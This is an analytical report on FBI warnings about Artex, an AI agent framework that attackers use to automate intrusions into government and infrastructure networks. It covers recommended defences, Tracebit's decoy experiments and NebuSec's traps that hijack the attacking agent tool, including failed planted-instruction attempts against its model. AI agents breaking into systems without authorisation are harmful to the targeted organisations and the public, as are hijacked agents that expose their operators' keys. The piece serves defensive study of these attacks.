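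That figure probably comes from Microsoft's work on Storm-0940, and many of the alert's other claims also cite outside sources in footnotes. In the December announcement, the FBI drew on "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations" to explain how Artex differs from similar tools. This evidence is closer to first-hand, but the bureau published few details that would let outsiders judge it. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

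In its December announcement, the FBI describes Artex as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. It says that AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure have run "since at least October". Such attacks must have begun earlier, because the FBI dates the malicious use of Artex to August. October may be when the campaigns it investigated started. The FBI also adds law enforcement to the list of targets. The reason may be the breach of the police database, which happened between the two warnings, but the FBI did not mention it.

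Todd reports in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that in November the FBI told ConnectWise customers to keep the affected connections switched off until ConnectWise issued instructions for restoring them. It also warned them not to delete the applications first, because that could destroy evidence. The FBI also asked victims of Artex attacks to report unusual charges for AI services, which might show that an attacker had been running agents at their expense.

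The December advice is more general. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the announcement also lists 102 network addresses connected with the activity. The FBI recommends checking these against current information before blocking any.

### "Super Intelligence"

The title of the December announcement refers to "Super Intelligence", which the text shortens to "SI". The FBI does not explain why it uses the term, but the reason is probably an executive order. President Trump signed the order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The November alert had already referred to "super intelligence (SI) agents".

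The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, but some still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The FBI did not claim that hackers now have such a system, although readers who know that meaning could take its title that way. Its November alert found that attackers' copies of Artex ran mostly on inexpensive Chinese models.

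### The main advice and the reasons for it

The FBI recommends making fewer systems reachable from the internet. It says AI-enabled attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Security teams often fix problems in order of severity, which can leave minor ones unfixed for months. A portal that reveals staff names, an old password in a shared file and an account with more access than it needs might each rank low, but together they could lead an intruder to a database of personal records. The FBI therefore advises organisations to start by fixing problems that lie on a path to critical systems, even if they rank low.

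The FBI recommends that organisations keep an inventory of every internet-facing application, including supplier portals and old services. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck told Todd that each one should have a named owner. He also pointed out that many of the weaknesses in the FBI's alert were not flaws in purchased software. No vendor will issue a patch, for example, for a password that an organisation's own programmers left in their code.

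The FBI also recommends that organisations replace programs' permanent credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only a specific task. Programs constantly sign in to other programs, often with keys that never expire, and few people watch the accounts they use. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust described Artex as "logging in with keys it finds lying around".

Expiry alone will not stop a fast intruder. A token that lasts an hour still gives a thief up to an hour of access, and the intruder in Amazon's 12.7-minute case was testing stolen credentials within ten seconds. Short expiry times help more with credentials forgotten in old files, or that a thief sells or saves for later. Against an agent that uses a token immediately, limiting what the token permits is probably more important.

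The FBI's most demanding recommendation is automatic containment, in which software revokes compromised credentials and isolates affected systems without waiting for a person, and security staff review the case afterwards. The FBI recommends this because these attacks move much faster than attacks by people. If a committee must approve the shutdown of a compromised application, Hogue-Spears suggests that the organisation check whether approval takes longer than the attack.

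Automatic containment can do harm when the software is wrong. The Agriculture Department's staff deliberately took systems offline in November, and farmers went without payments for days. A false alarm could have the same effect if software could shut down a payment system. An attacker who learned what triggered the response could also trigger it on purpose. Suspending one employee's account for an hour causes little disruption, so an agency could start with measures like that and decide in advance which systems need a person's approval before software can shut them down.

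By contrast, the FBI recommends that a person approve any payment or any change to a record or setting by an organisation's own AI tool if the tool reads emails, invoices or other outside material in which an attacker could hide instructions. The two recommendations are consistent because staff can usually restore an account that software has wrongly suspended, but may never recover a payment to a criminal.

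### How much time defenders have

Three hours is much less time than most organisations have taken to discover an intruder. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, reported in 2025 that the median was 11 days in the cases it had investigated from the previous year, or 88 times as long. An organisation that halved that time would still discover such an attack more than five days after the intruder gained privileged access. However, Mandiant's figure predates Artex, and noisy agents may be easier to discover.

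Government deadlines for fixing software flaws are longer still. CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and a 2021 directive requires civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. Ankura's *CTIX Flash Update* (2026), dated 9 January, reported that agencies had until 28 January to fix one of them. Those 19 days are 152 times as long as three hours. CISA can set shorter deadlines, and in July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix networking products.

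These ratios compare timescales and don't measure an agency's chance of stopping an attack. The three-hour figure comes from some of the successful intrusions and covers only the time until the intruder gained privileged access, which is often before the worst damage. Detecting an intruder on the second day could still prevent data theft on the third. The patching deadline runs from the day CISA lists a flaw, and an agency that fixes the flaw before an attacker arrives is safe from it however fast the attacker is. An agency that takes the full 19 days gives AI agents that continuously scan the internet many chances to find the flaw first.

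Google's incident responders recorded one attacker going from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in one case in only 15 minutes, according to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. These times aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's because Google's start later, when the attacker already has an account.

In a hypothetical case, an agency receives a clear alert five minutes after an intruder compromises an account. An analyst opens it half an hour later, takes an hour to confirm the attack and waits another hour for permission to disable the account. The agency would be ready to act 155 minutes after the compromise, soon enough to interrupt the four-hour intrusion but 140 minutes too late for the 15-minute one. Software that suspended the account as soon as the alert arrived could interrupt both. Hiring faster analysts would help with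 many intrusions, but the fastest ones require either an automatic response or defences that keep the intruder out.

### Whether the attacks are stealthy or new

Joe Lin of Twenty argues that attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth, Constantin reported. The FBI agrees that Artex is noisy. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, by the breach-response company Arete, describes rapid account creation and repeated probing. Arete thinks this activity may give defenders an early opportunity to detect an intruder.

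Others stress that the attacks are familiar. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that "we know how to defend against this stuff", because the agents only do what people would do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026) summarises CISA's similar advice more cautiously, saying that basic security practice still stops "many" of the attacks.

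The FBI's November alert describes agents trying several ways to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts across a Windows network. Protective software on the machines blocked these attempts. Ordinary defences can therefore stop these agents where an organisation has installed them, but the agents also look for unprotected machines. The alert records them checking which computers lacked CrowdStrike's protection.

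This may explain why people who agree about the techniques disagree about the danger. If an organisation has properly secured 990 of its 1,000 internet-facing services, a human intruder with time to examine 20 at random would miss all ten weak ones about 82% of the time. An agent that examines all 1,000 will reach every weak one. Neither attacker needs a new technique, and good practice would stop both, but leaving 1% of services weak is no longer fairly safe.

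The noise an agent makes also helps defenders only if someone acts on it. Tracebit describes two examples from Google's findings. In one intrusion, an agent generated 240 log entries while trying to turn access to a database into control of the server. An analyst would have had to pick those out of everything else the system recorded in that hour while the agent kept working. In another, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the organisation's staff. Google argues that even prompt detection does little good if the attacker still achieves the objective.

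Lin is probably right about stealth, but this doesn't contradict the claim that defenders have less time. His point about depth has less support. Microsoft found that Storm-0940 had gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, even though most of its attempts failed. A group that attacks hundreds of organisations can let agents find the few easy ones and then have people explore those slowly. Lin's company makes offensive tools, so he knows the trade-offs well but may have a commercial reason to see free tools as crude.

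### Tracebit's 59 runs

Tracebit sells decoys that organisations place inside their networks. Its researcher Alessandro Brucato tested whether they would catch agents running Artex, and published the results on 18 November. The company built a replica of an Amazon cloud environment, with real routes to more powerful accounts and protected data, and planted nine traps in it. The agents started with limited access, as if an attacker had already stolen an ordinary account. The test used AntiFox, the fork of Artex, with six models.

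In all 59 runs the agents touched at least one decoy, usually within five minutes. They reached a confirmed objective in 11 of the 59 runs (19%), compared with 58 of 60 (97%) in an otherwise similar test without traps or decoys. The results by model were:

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
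| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None reached |

A defender's time to respond is the gap between the model touching a decoy and reaching an objective. The difference between the median times is about 11 minutes for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 46 minutes for GLM-5.3. These figures are rough because the decoy times cover all runs, while the objective times cover only successful ones, and two of the models had only one successful run each. The analyst in the earlier example took 155 minutes, which would have been too late in every case.

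A decoy alert also saves time because it is easy to interpret. It identifies one suspicious account, which software could suspend at once. Decoys therefore suit the FBI's advice on automatic containment, because such a specific alert reduces the risk of cutting off a real employee.

The detection rate was perfect largely because the agents searched so widely. One of Artex's status displays showed that it had tested 248 of 349 systems and resources, or 71%. An agent that covered that share of a network at random would miss all nine scattered decoys only about once in 70,000 attempts. An intruder who examined 10% of the network would miss all nine about 39% of the time. Decoys should therefore work best against broad, hasty searches like Artex's, and less well against an attacker who already knows which system to go to.

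Tracebit tested its own type of product in an environment it had designed. The agents started inside, so the results don't show whether decoys would help keep an attacker out. A real operator could also stop an agent that seemed to be chasing decoys and send it elsewhere. Ten runs per model are too few to rank most of the models, although GLM-5.3's five successes in nine runs suggest that a trap may work against one model but not another. Still, the difference between 97% and 19% is too large to be chance.

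Other research suggests deception works on AI attackers. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a 2025 paper presented at a USENIX security conference, reported that a set of such defences protected all 11 practice machines in its test. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human testers. It concludes that decoys still work on AI, but for different reasons than on people. A decoy designed to fool people may therefore need changes before an organisation relies on it against AI agents.

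### NebuSec's traps

The security company NebuSec tested a more aggressive defence. It built seven fake targets that could run NebuSec's code inside a copy of Artex that attacked them, and released the targets as open source on 28 November. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes the tests.

NebuSec tested an unmodified copy of Artex 0.3.15 with default settings and a clean installation for each run. It ran each of the first six traps three times with DeepSeek and three times with GPT-5.6, for 36 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if NebuSec's code completed four separate tasks inside the tool. Of the 36 runs, 33 (92%) succeeded, usually in under three minutes and once in 27 seconds. The seventh trap worked in all 8 of its runs. All eight attempts to manipulate the language model directly with planted instructions failed.

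The seventh trap worked in all eight of its runs, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 63%, and NebuSec designed the trap using what it had learned from the first 36 runs. All the results come from laboratory tests of one version of the tool. Other forks may behave differently, and an operator who isolated the agents properly would lose much less if a trap worked. David warns that the results are not a real-world success rate.

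The tests show that agents can put the people who run them at risk. In the version NebuSec studied, the operator's keys were in the same environment as the agents' work, so a successful trap could expose the keys. NebuSec published its traps for research, but a criminal could also use them against a legitimate penetration tester, much as criminals used Artex against organisations that had never agreed to a test. David's main advice is to run each task in a disposable, isolated environment with no secrets and limited network access.

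Using such a trap against a real attacker could be a crime. NebuSec warns that hacking back without authorisation is illegal in many jurisdictions. The main US hacking statute has no general exception for victims who retaliate. Bills in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some forms of retaliation, but they did not pass. NebuSec limited its own public trap to collecting basic information and disconnecting.

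Striking back could also harm the wrong person. The attacking computer may be a rented server that holds other customers' data, a machine whose owner left an Artex console open for strangers to use, or one belonging to an authorised tester who made a mistake. A decoy that only records what an intruder does on the defender's own network avoids most of these problems, and Tracebit's results suggest that it can still be useful.

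Attackers can also repair their tools once they learn how a trap works. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports flaws that researchers have found in Artex, but the expert Jungco consulted, from the security company Arctic Wolf, concentrated on detection, prevention and containment. That is probably sensible, since those measures don't depend on attackers using a faulty version.

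### The government's capacity to respond

Many of these recommendations require staff. CISA, the agency that helps civilian departments carry them out, has been "depleted by job cuts" and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. News organisations reported in mid-2025 that about 1,000 people, close to a third of its workforce, had left.

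CISA's duties have become more urgent over the same period, as attackers have started using AI hacking tools. In an alert on the subject, to which Canada's cyber agency contributed, CISA recommends that organisations rehearse their response and name people with the authority to contain an incident, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Naming those people in advance could have saved the analyst in the earlier example much of the hour spent waiting for permission.

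No public evidence shows that the cuts at CISA delayed the response to any of the autumn's federal breaches, though it is reasonable to expect a smaller agency to help fewer victims or take longer to help them. CISA is not responsible for protecting the intelligence agencies' own systems, so the cuts are more relevant to the Agriculture Department breach than to the one at the CIA. Bennie Thompson, who called on the administration to rebuild the agency, is a senior member of the opposition party and has a political reason to blame the cuts.

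The lack of a confirmed director matters less for CISA's daily work, because an acting director can publish alerts and send out response teams. It may matter more when CISA has to ask Congress for money or persuade another department to take a system offline. Jay Clayton was also acting White House cyber director while running ODNI, so neither of the main civilian cybersecurity posts had a permanent, full-time occupant when the breaches came to light.

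State and local governments may feel CISA's losses more than federal departments do. A small county seldom has staff watching its network at night, let alone software it trusts to cut off accounts. In September 2025 CISA also ended its funding agreement with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given these governments warnings and free security services.

The FBI has started a 90-day campaign called Countershift to help organisations defend against fast AI-run intrusions, according to *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026). If the campaign began around 1 December, when Otto reported it, it will end around 1 March 2027. Replacing permanent credentials throughout a large agency could easily take longer than 90 days, because staff have to find every program that uses one and check that it still works after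 the change.

The bureau also plans to use AI agents. Its cyber strategy, which CyberScoop quotes, says it will use AI to sort large amounts of data, decide which victims to notify first and "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors where operationally appropriate". The FBI can do some things to attackers that a private company can't. In 2021, for example, it obtained court permission to remove intruders' programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers. Faster notification could help a victim who doesn't yet know about a breach, but in the quickest intrusions even a prompt call would come too late to stop the attacker from gaining privileged access.
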